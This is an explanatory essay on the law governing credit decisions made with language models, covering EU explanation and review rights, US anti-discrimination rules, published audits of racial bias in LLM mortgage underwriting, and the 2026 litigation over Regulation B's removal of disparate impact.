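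Article 15 also gives applicants access to their personal data, including data the lender has generated about them. In the hypothetical case where the language model misread an applicant's transfers to a sibling, the applicant could therefore ask to see the wrong debt-to-income ratio and have it corrected. A US notice can leave that ratio out. These rights apply even if a human made the decision.

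Austrian law generally excluded access to information if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that considers the information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. If a lender uses a vendor's language model, the secrets might include the vendor's hidden instructions and the model's weights. The lender can't hand over secrets it doesn't have, so its contract should require the vendor to supply them to an authority. But secrecy can rarely justify giving the applicant no explanation, since one like the example above reveals hardly anything about the vendor's technology.

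### Consumer loans since November 2026

The GDPR's rights to human intervention and to an explanation both depend largely on Article 22, so a lender with a genuinely independent reviewer may avoid them. The new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), goes further for consumer loans. Its Article 18 requires lenders to assess thoroughly whether a consumer can repay, and gives the consumer additional rights if that assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data".

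Those consumers can demand human intervention from the lender, including a clear explanation of the assessment that covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision.

The Directive's "involves" is much broader than the GDPR's "solely", so a lender has these duties even if an employee carefully reviews every application. They should also apply when a language model only extracts the debt-to-income ratio from bank statements for a human underwriter. Because the duties fall on the lender, it has to give the explanation even if a vendor runs the model.

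Article 18 doesn't specify who must conduct the review or how, so an applicant who complains about a rubber-stamped refusal could get the same reviewer again. If the employee who accepted 995 of 1,000 scores looks at the score again and confirms it, the applicant has gained very little. But a right to give one's view makes sense only if the reviewer can act on it. When the hypothetical applicant explains the transfers to a sibling, the reviewer should be able to correct the ratio and have the application scored again.

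Article 18 also limits the information a lender may use. The information must be relevant and accurate, describe the consumer's finances, and be necessary and proportionate for the loan. Lenders may not use social networks or rely exclusively on credit history. The invented scorecard meets the second requirement because it includes the debt-to-income ratio. Lenders also may not use the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin and trade union membership. The GDPR allows an automated decision to use such data with explicit consent, but Article 18 contains no such exception.

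These limits are easy to respect when the model receives only five fields, but hard when it receives raw text. Six months of bank transactions may include union dues, donations to a church and payments to a clinic, so a lender that pastes them all into a prompt has probably included forbidden information. It would do better to extract income and regular expenses first and score only those, although the extracting model would still read the rest. If the scoring model can search the web, the lender should switch that off, since the model might find the applicant's social media profiles.

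The Directive excludes credit secured by a mortgage but covers many small purchases on credit. Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026) reports that lenders in Finland must now generally check whether a customer can repay, even if the credit is free of interest and charges. Lenders won't have an underwriter review every small purchase, so they will automate most of these checks, and many more people will have the right to demand human intervention.

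A directive binds private lenders only through national law, so an applicant's rights depend on whether their country has transposed it. Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Open Banking Tracker's *CCD2 Explained* reports that 23 of the 27 missed the adoption deadline, and several industry associations asked for the rules to be delayed by a year.

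Denmark's parliament passed its law implementing CCD2 with effect from 20 November, according to Monthio's *CCD2 implementation. What has happened and what it means for lenders*. The retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) reports that Austria's Consumer Credit Act 2026 took effect the same day. New rules also took effect that day in Finland and, according to MOZ's *Online-Shopping*, in Germany. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* reported two days later that implementation still varied, so lenders that operate across borders have to check each country's law.

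### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a lender's decision based on such a system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. As in the Directive, the right applies even if a human reviews the decision, because it is enough that the decision is based on the system's output. The duty falls on the "deployer", which is the lender that uses the system, not the vendor that supplies it.

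Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right. The GDPR and the Directive already provide it for most consumer loans, so Article 86 will add little there. It matters more for mortgages, which the Directive doesn't cover, and for business loans to sole traders, who aren't consumers when they borrow for their business. If a language model scores such an application but an underwriter genuinely makes the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply, and Article 86 may be the applicant's only route to an explanation.

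The start date of Article 86 is unclear. In June 2026 the Council approved an amendment to the Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Applicants can therefore count on Article 86 only from 2 December 2027, though a cautious lender would answer requests now.

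### How the American duty differs

| Rule | When it applies | Who must act | Must the applicant ask? | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Any adverse action, by a person or a model | Lender | Only if the lender left the reasons out of its notice | Principal reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions, including scores that determine them | Controller, so the lender or a scoring company | Yes, though general information comes unprompted | Logic, and how it led to the result |
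| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer credit other than mortgages, if the assessment involves automation | Lender | Yes, though notice of the refusal and of these rights comes unprompted | Explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a human review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output | Lender | Yes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

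The American rule is simpler and covers more refusals, because it applies whether or not a model was involved. It also helps applicants who wouldn't think to ask for the reasons, since many lenders include them in the refusal letter. Article 18 of the Directive requires lenders to tell applicants of a refusal without delay, but not to volunteer the reasons.

An explanation that satisfies US law may not satisfy EU law, and vice versa. "Share of card limits in use; recent missed payment" could be a good US statement of reasons, but it would be insufficient under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because it doesn't explain how the lender reached its decision. An EU lender might truthfully tell an applicant that a lower debt-to-income ratio would have led to approval. But if the applicant's actual ratio had helped their score, it couldn't be a principal reason in the United States.

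A lender that scores applicants with a language model could vary each part of the prompt and use the same measurements both to name the factors that hurt the applicant most and to report how the score changed. The right to human review has no counterpart in ECOA or Regulation B. If the model gets a ratio wrong and a US lender's notice accurately names that ratio as a reason for the decision, neither requires the lender to let the applicant dispute the error with a person.

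## Different treatment and proxies for race, sex or age

A lender that accurately explains a refusal may still have broken the law. Two US laws forbid disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, either openly or through a proxy. A proxy is a neutral-looking input that stands in for the characteristic, as a neighbourhood can for race.

ECOA applies to all types of credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which amended the regulation, lists the grounds on which ECOA prohibits discrimination: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. Mortgage lenders must also obey the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans. That act doesn't mention age or marital status, but it adds disability and familial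 status, which mainly concerns households with children.

### Different treatment without intent to harm

Under the CFPB's commentary, disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". An underwriter who asks only Latino applicants for extra documents breaks the rule even if they believe they treat everyone alike. The rule covers all dealings between lender and applicant, so it applies to interest rates and paperwork as well as refusals.

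A language model can produce the same result even if nobody at the lender is thinking about race. Suppose the prompt includes the applicant's name and the cut-off is 0.60. The same application scores 0.61 with a name common among white Americans and 0.58 with a name common among Black Americans, so the lender accepts the first and refuses the second. The model learned from its training text which names go with which group, and what people write about those groups.

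One such pair is weak evidence, because a language model's score can shift with almost any change to the text. A second white-associated name might also have produced 0.58. To show that race made the difference, a tester needs to try many names from each group and check how much the score moves when both names come from the same group.

### Why deleting the field is not enough

A developer can remove sex from a scorecard simply by deleting a column. Sex can then affect the total only through the remaining lines. The invented scorecard has five, so someone can check what each might stand in for. The age of the oldest account, for example, could stand in for the applicant's age, since a 22-year-old can't have a 20-year-old account.

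A prompt that contains only those five numbers is almost as easy to check. Free text is much harder. Take four payments from an invented bank statement:

> Howard University Alumni Association, 40.00
> Transfer to family in Guatemala, 200.00
> Hearing-aid batteries, 12.50
> Prenatal vitamins, 18.00

Howard is a historically Black university, so the first line hints at race. The others hint at national origin, age and sex. Deleting a field labelled "race" or "sex" leaves these clues in place. The lender could remove revealing lines, but it would have to anticipate every clue, and the next applicant's statement will contain different ones. It would also lose information it needs, such as a regular transfer of 200, which is a real expense. If the applicant writes a letter to explain a missed payment, the spelling and vocabulary may suggest their first language or where they grew up. The safest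 course, as under the EU's consumer credit rules, is probably to extract amounts and dates and score only those.

A pretrained language model has also learned associations between names, schools, places and groups that a scorecard lacks. A scorecard fitted to past loans might pick up a link between a postcode and default, but nothing in it represents who lives there. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, looked for these associations inside Mistral 7B, a small open model. They recorded how its internal activity changed when a prompt described an applicant as Black or white, and then replaced race with the name of a university. The university's name produced a strong response similar to the one produced by stated race.

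According to a comment the CFPB revised this year in its official commentary, credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment", though problems could arise where a lender combines them with individual discretion. This description fits a scorecard, which gives everyone the same points for the same facts, but it fits poorly for a model whose score may depend on a name.

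### The 2026 comment on proxies

Since 21 July 2026, the commentary has also contained a new comment on proxies, added by the rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Under the comment, ECOA doesn't forbid practices that are neutral on their face. The only exception is for neutral criteria that function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that objects to the change, gives this as the current text.

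An applicant who relies on the exception has to show that a neutral criterion served as a proxy for a protected trait and that someone intended it to. Intent to help a protected group also counts, so a lender that added universities to its prompt to approve more Black applicants would be using a forbidden proxy.

Somebody chose every line of a scorecard, so a court can examine that person's intention. A pretrained model, however, may use a proxy that nobody chose. Its developer trained it on general text, perhaps without considering lending, and the lender gave it a bank statement to learn about the applicant's income. A court could not plausibly look for the intention in the model itself, since ECOA's duties fall on creditors.

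The comment doesn't specify whose intention it means. "Designed" could refer to the vendor, so a lender might be liable for a model into which the vendor had deliberately built a preference, even without knowing about it. "Applied" seems to refer to the lender, and most disputes would probably be about that word, because developers of general-purpose models have no obvious reason to favour one group of borrowers.

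The hard case is a lender that tests its model, finds that applicants with Black-associated names score lower, and keeps using it because it is profitable. Read narrowly, the comment doesn't cover this lender, which knows about the effect but isn't aiming for it. An applicant could cite the CFPB's remark, in a passage on punitive damages, that reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour, but this helps only a little because the remark doesn't concern proxies. Industry groups asked the agency to state that statistical gaps alone never prove disparate treatment, but it declined and left the question to the courts.

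A narrow reading would give lenders a reason not to test their models, since testing could produce knowledge that might count against them. Regulation B's incentives for self-testing may weaken that reason.

It is also unclear how the new comment fits with the older one, which doesn't require conscious intent. The natural way to reconcile them is to apply the older comment when the protected characteristic itself drives the decision and the new one to neutral criteria. Either could apply to a model that marks an applicant down for a Black-sounding name. The lender can argue that a name is a neutral fact and that nobody set out to use it as a proxy, while the applicant can argue that a name isn't a credit criterion at all. If the name changes the decision only because of its racial association, the model is responding to race, which is ordinary disparate treatment.

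The applicant seems to have the better argument about names, because a name has no bearing on repayment. The argument is weaker for inputs with some financial meaning. A neighbourhood helps predict a house's sale price, and a degree helps predict future income, so a lender can plausibly claim that the model was responding to that financial information. The comment is less than five months old, and courts may read it differently or reject its interpretation of ECOA. It also interprets only ECOA, so a mortgage applicant can still bring a claim under the Fair Housing Act, where the comment doesn't apply.

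### How models respond to race

Auditors look for disparate treatment by giving a model pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of the applicant's race. The main audits of language models all concern mortgages.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of GPT-4 Turbo on 6,000 loan applications, created by varying the credit score and stated race in 1,000 real ones. The model recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was widest for low credit scores and risky loans. A later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), also signalled race through names and locations, and found gaps in the same direction across several generations of models.

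Cook and Kazinnik's results are less uniform. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants and asked five open models from mid-2024 what interest rate to offer. One version of the prompt gave only a credit score and a signal of race, and another added income, loan size and other financial details. The signal was either stated race or a university, Howard or Brigham Young. The table shows how much more the models charged the Black applicant or the Howard graduate, in hundredths of a percentage point (basis points):

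| Model | Credit score only, race stated | Credit score only, university | Full details, race stated | Full details, university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 42 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 1 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 27 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | −13 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 24 | 16 | 12 |

When applications included full details and the applicant's race, all five models set higher rates for Black applicants on average, although they gave both versions of an application the same rate in most cases. Command R strongly favoured Black applicants when it had little other information. When the only other detail was a low credit score, Mistral set higher rates for Black applicants, but its confidence that the bank should approve them was also higher.

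The direction of the racial gap could also change with the role the prompt assigned. When Cook and Kazinnik told Mistral that it was a white loan officer, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants. When they told it that it was a Black loan officer, it charged Black applicants 37 basis points less than white applicants. With full details, it charged Black applicants slightly more in both roles.

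The comparison of universities does not isolate the effect of race. Nearly all students at Brigham Young belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so a model might be responding to religion or to the school's reputation. ECOA also prohibits discrimination based on religion, so whether the model responds to race or religion might not matter to an applicant.

For comparison, Cook and Kazinnik cite research on real mortgages that found a gap of 13.1 basis points before adjusting for borrowers' finances and 6.5 after. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* found that applicants' observable risk explained most of the racial disparity in refusals at real lenders. Risk factors missing from the data probably explained some of the remaining gap of one to two percentage points.

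### Equal decisions from a model that still registers race

The most reassuring result comes from *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two Bank of England researchers. They gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decision changed with the name in 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B showed no gap either.

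A lender would have difficulty defending those 22 pairs in a lawsuit. A refused applicant could show that they would have got the loan under a different name, and the lender would have to reply that its model's decisions vary slightly arbitrarily with names in general.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the models' internal activity on the two versions of each application. The average difference grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished just before the output. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the model's activity while it processed an application. In Gemma's middle layers, shifting the activity in the "Black" direction made the model refuse almost all of 32 applications with white names that it had approved. Shifting it the other way for refused applications with Black names produced few approvals. In Qwen, the method worked best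 on applications with Black names, and in Llama it didn't reliably change decisions.

This is weaker evidence of bias than it may sound. The largest push was 40 times the natural difference, so the experiment shows that information about race could sway the decision under artificial conditions. In a control test, differences between names from the same group had much less effect, but those differences were also much smaller. If a model represents race internally but gives both applicants the same decision, it hasn't treated them differently.

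The balance may be fragile. Tripathy and Buckmann could make Gemma disfavour Black applicants by rewording its instructions without mentioning race, or by retraining a tiny part of it. They did this on purpose, but lenders also edit prompts and fine-tune models, so a clean audit applies only to the version that the lender tested.

### The same refusal with different reasons

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the largest of these audits. The researchers started with 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each application with the same finances, but set in a mostly white area of the same city with similar local income. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters judged both versions under four sets of instructions, for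 a total of 267,936 decisions.

The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents in the area but not the applicant's race. Three of the four models refused applications clearly more often when they were set in a minority area, while Mistral showed almost no gap anywhere. The widest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the same applications when the area was changed to a white one. Gaps were smaller for Asian areas than for Black and Hispanic ones.

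Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the models that treated names equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's test. An audit result therefore applies to a particular prompt as much as to a model, and a lender can learn little from a vendor's general certificate of fairness.

Agarwal and colleagues also had the models choose from the nine standard reasons that mortgage lenders report for refusals. When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one in the minority area. Even Mistral did this, although its decisions looked fair. For Hispanic areas in New York, Mistral gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the white-area versions. For the same areas, Llama 3.1 cited collateral in 39.7% of refusals, compared with 25.4% for the white-area versions, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both.

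Llama-Open-Finance, a version of Llama trained on financial text, cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for Black areas in Georgia and 45.9% for matched applications from white areas, although the prompt contained no credit history. A letter giving either applicant that reason would be inaccurate under Regulation B, and one giving "other" would not be specific enough. Giving one group vaguer or less accurate reasons could also be disparate treatment, because ECOA's ban covers any aspect of a credit transaction. This applies even if the lender refuses both groups equally often, so an audit of approval rates alone would not detect the problem.

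### Telling the model to ignore race

In their 2024 experiment, Bowen and colleagues found that telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the gap. In the 2025 version, they reported that simple changes to the prompt reduce disparities. Cook and Kazinnik doubted that such prompts would be enough. They saw race affecting the models' internal activity at several stages and suspected that an instruction might hide the bias without removing it.

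Agarwal and colleagues tested three such instructions. One told the model to be fair and comply with ECOA. Another told it that the neighbourhood's demographics must not influence its decision or reasons. The last cast it as a fair-lending examiner and warned that such influence would be illegal. These are the average gaps in refusal rates between the two versions, in percentage points:

| Instruction | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Open-Finance 8B |
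|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 4.1 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| Comply with ECOA | 0.7 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Act as an examiner | 1.8 | 3.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 |

The direct instruction to ignore the neighbourhood worked best overall, but it still left Llama 3.1 with a gap of more than five points. The examiner role made three of the four models worse. The instructions also affected the reasons the models gave. Without an instruction, the models gave "other" significantly more often for the minority area in 20 of 60 comparisons, which covered four models, five states and three groups. That number rose to 35 when the prompt mentioned ECOA and 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15 with the direct instruction. Llama 3.1 began to cite credit history more often for minority areas under all three instructions.

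These results don't refute Bowen and colleagues, who used larger commercial models. Agarwal and colleagues also sent their prompts in a format that the models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. The studies suggest that an instruction can work well in one model and backfire in another, and a lender can only find out by testing it. Where possible, a lender should remove the information from the prompt, since no instruction would have been needed if the prompt had left out the minority percentage.

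Telling a language model to ignore race may protect the lender more than the applicant. Under the new comment on proxies, the instruction is decent evidence that the lender didn't intend to discriminate, whether or not the model followed it.

Lenders with access to a model's weights can also change its internal signals directly. Cook and Kazinnik subtracted part of the signal for race as the model ran, which cut the gaps in interest rates by about a third on average and by around 70% at best. The change never made the rates equal for every pair.

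### Do the audits apply to real lenders?

A sensible lender would probably not use prompts like these, which either stated race or came close to it and left out much of what underwriters normally see. Agarwal and colleagues had no credit scores, and they acknowledge that the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because the prompts gave them so little else. Cook and Kazinnik's results partly support this explanation, since adding financial details shrank the gap for three of their five models. The gaps therefore don't reliably predict how a careful lender's system would behave. They are better evidence that these models can respond to race, which is a reason to test any system that includes free text.

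The small size of the models is a less convincing objection, because Llama 3.1 70B had a wider gap in interest rates than the 8B version when both were given full financial details. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, an abstract by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025), also reports disparities in models from three leading developers.

A better objection is that the audited models are old. The open models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the audits covers the strongest models of late 2026. Developers have worked on bias since then, and Gemma 3, the newest model in the audits, had no gap in its decisions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much more capable, still wrote different letters to white and non-white applicants in the law school admissions study described earlier. Whether current leading models treat mortgage applicants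 equally is an open question.

All of these audits tested race, so there is even less evidence about sex and age. A lender could test its own system for both fairly cheaply by rerunning past applications with a different first name or graduation year. It would need to choose the age-related changes carefully, since Regulation B lets a lender consider how close an applicant is to retirement.

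## Disparate impact in US law

A lender can apply the same rules to every applicant and still refuse one group far more often than another. Under US law, a neutral practice has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. An applicant doesn't have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate. This matters for language models because they can learn harmful patterns that nobody chose or noticed.

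Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact claims. They remain available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans in some states.

### The three steps

The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company couldn't show that they had anything to do with performing the jobs. Applied to lending, a claim has three steps:

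1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the lender had a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or policy that serves its purpose comparably well with a smaller disparity.

Suppose a lender gives its language-model scorer the five characteristics from the invented scorecard plus six months of bank transactions. It then reruns the same applications without the transactions and estimates how many of the approved loans would default:

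| What the model receives | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approved loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics and transactions | 60% | 45% | 3.0% |
| Characteristics only | 60% | 54% | 3.1% |

The transactions widen the gap in approvals from 6 to 15 percentage points, so an applicant can point to them as the cause. The lender can correctly reply that the transactions help predict default. The remaining question is whether one extra default per thousand loans makes the second version a worse way to meet the lender's need.

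Regulation B's old commentary allowed a practice with a disparate impact if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve "as well" by means with less disparate impact. The commentary didn't settle how much worse an alternative had to be before a lender could reject it. Its example was a minimum income for an overdraft line, which might exclude more women than men but would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

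The first step, in which the applicant has to identify a practice, is harder when a language model does the scoring. On a scorecard, the practice can be a single line. With a language model, the disparity might come from the transactions, the wording of the instructions or associations the model learned in training. In employment cases, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets workers challenge a whole decision process if its elements can't be separated. Borrowers could argue for the same treatment, but the Fair Housing Act has no such provision. A lender that has rerun its applications with different prompts, as in the example, will find it hard to argue that nobody can tell what caused the disparity.

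### Federal agencies stop enforcing the doctrine

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order instructs agencies to remove the doctrine from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The order can't repeal a statute or stop a borrower from suing.

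Later that year, two banking supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, removed disparate impact from their fair lending examinations. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the CFPB's rule as the next in a series of federal moves to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many lenders that aren't banks, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

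The CFPB published its rule on 22 April 2026. Since 1977, Regulation B had contained a sentence mentioning an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The CFPB deleted that sentence and added one stating that the test does not apply under ECOA. It received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted the text unchanged.

Many opponents raised AI, arguing that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision, so applicants need a claim that doesn't depend on intent. The CFPB replied that ECOA still covers neutral policies that lenders use as proxies or pretexts for discrimination. It added that disparate-impact liability might burden AI developers and hold back models that could expand access to credit. The reply about proxies doesn't answer the objection, because the new comment on proxies still requires intent.

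### Does ECOA cover unintended effects?

ECOA forbids lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" race, sex and the other protected characteristics. The CFPB argues that this phrase doesn't refer to the effects of an action, whereas other anti-discrimination laws contain language that does. For example, the Fair Housing Act forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that age-discrimination provision but not under a neighbouring one that, like ECOA, prohibits discrimination without such language.

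The best reply comes from section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in home loans "because of" race and also has no language about effects. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Texas Department of Housing & Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the section covers disparate impact. Similar wording in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act should therefore cover disparate impact in other lending, such as car loans.

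The CFPB distinguishes the Fair Housing Act from ECOA by their exemptions. Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. That exemption would be pointless if the Act covered only disparate treatment, so Congress must have assumed that it covered more. ECOA's exemptions instead allow what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as considering age in a validated scoring system. The distinction is reasonable, but the CFPB concedes that the Court gave little explanation of how it read section 805(a), so it is hard to know how much depended on the exemption.

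Opponents of the rule also rely on a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers the report insufficient without support in the statute's text. Some of its supporters add that the report came two years after Congress first enacted the ban on discrimination. That objection is weak because Congress re-enacted the whole of ECOA in 1976, when it already had the report.

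ECOA also bases punitive damages partly on "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional". Opponents infer from this that a lender can break the law unintentionally. The CFPB reads the phrase as distinguishing degrees of intent, which is possible but less natural.

The CFPB also makes a constitutional argument. It fears that lenders will balance outcomes by race to avoid liability, and so treat individuals differently because of their race. This objection is serious when a lender sets a lower cut-off for one group, but has less force when a lender takes two models that predict default equally well, chooses the one with the smaller gap in outcomes between groups, and applies it to everyone in the same way.

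Lower courts have mostly sided with borrowers on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, though without much analysis. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit accepted such claims in 1982. The Fifth Circuit did too, but the Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds. The D.C. and Sixth Circuits assumed without deciding that such claims exist. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have had to interpret statutes for themselves, so neither the old regulation nor the new one binds them.

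The argument from section 805(a) seems strong enough for borrowers to win in some lower courts. Winning would probably be harder in the Supreme Court, which gives the most weight to a statute's text. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog by lawyers, notes that ECOA lacks the language that usually supports disparate impact and suggests that the Court's conservative majority may well reject such claims.

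### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026. In their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), they argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of decisions by Congress, regulators and courts. They also object to how the CFPB made the rule, including its cost-benefit analysis, and claim that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. WBK's *Litigation Developments* (2026) counts six legal theories in all.

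The two companies have a commercial interest in the case. They analyse lenders' models and sell software for doing so, and they expect demand to fall if banks no longer have to check algorithms for accidental bias, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. Both sides have asked, or will ask, for a judgment without a trial. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs' motion was due on 29 September and the CFPB's on 10 November. The plaintiffs' next filing is due on 22 December and the CFPB's final one on 12 January 2027. A ruling is therefore unlikely before then, and the losing side will probably appeal.

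On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a separate suit in federal court in Massachusetts. The Legal Defense Fund and NCLC represent them. The plaintiffs challenge the rule's removal of disparate impact, its narrowing of the ban on discouraging applicants, and its restrictions on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to an NCLC announcement (Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second suit against the rule. State attorneys general opposed the proposal in their comments, but no state appears to have sued over it.

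A borrower can bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA now, without waiting for these cases, and ask the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. But a lender sued over a decision made since July would surely invoke ECOA's good-faith defence, which applies even if a court later strikes the rule down. Borrowers generally have five years to sue, so they can also challenge older decisions. The defence is much less useful to lenders in those cases, because the regulation then in force warned them about the effects test.

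### Home loans

The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and neither the executive order nor the CFPB's rule can change that. The decision also helps lenders because it requires plaintiffs to identify the policy that caused a disparity, so a difference in approval rates is not enough by itself.

As NCLC explains, the Act applies to home equity loans, second mortgages and loans to improve or maintain a home, as well as loans to buy one. An unsecured personal loan can therefore fall under the Act if the borrower wants the money for a new roof. A lender can identify such loans by asking applicants what the money is for.

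On 14 January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its own regulation on disparate impact. The repeal was still only a proposal when NCLC described it in mid-2026. Repeal would leave courts without HUD's detailed rules on who has to prove what, but borrowers could still sue because the claim comes from the Fair Housing Act itself.

The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover discrimination based on age or income from public assistance. If a lender using a language model refuses older mortgage applicants more often without intending to discriminate, they have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's view that ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims.

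### State law

According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, and California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are among those with strong laws. Not all of the state statutes cover disparate impact, and some apply only to housing. State courts interpret them independently, so the CFPB's view of ECOA should carry little weight there.

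New Jersey has some of the clearest state rules on disparate impact. Its civil rights agency adopted regulations in December 2025 that set out how disparate impact works under the state's anti-discrimination law, including for automated decisions. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in a letter that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

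California's housing law covers disparate impact in home lending. For most other loans, borrowers would have to use the Unruh Civil Rights Act, under which courts generally require intentional discrimination. A personal-loan applicant may therefore have a weaker disparate-impact claim in California than in New Jersey.

The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI law required lenders to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027, and the duties Crosman describes in it set no limit on disparities between groups. These duties might still help borrowers find evidence, since an applicant who sees the data behind a refusal may discover that the lender considered their university or neighbourhood.

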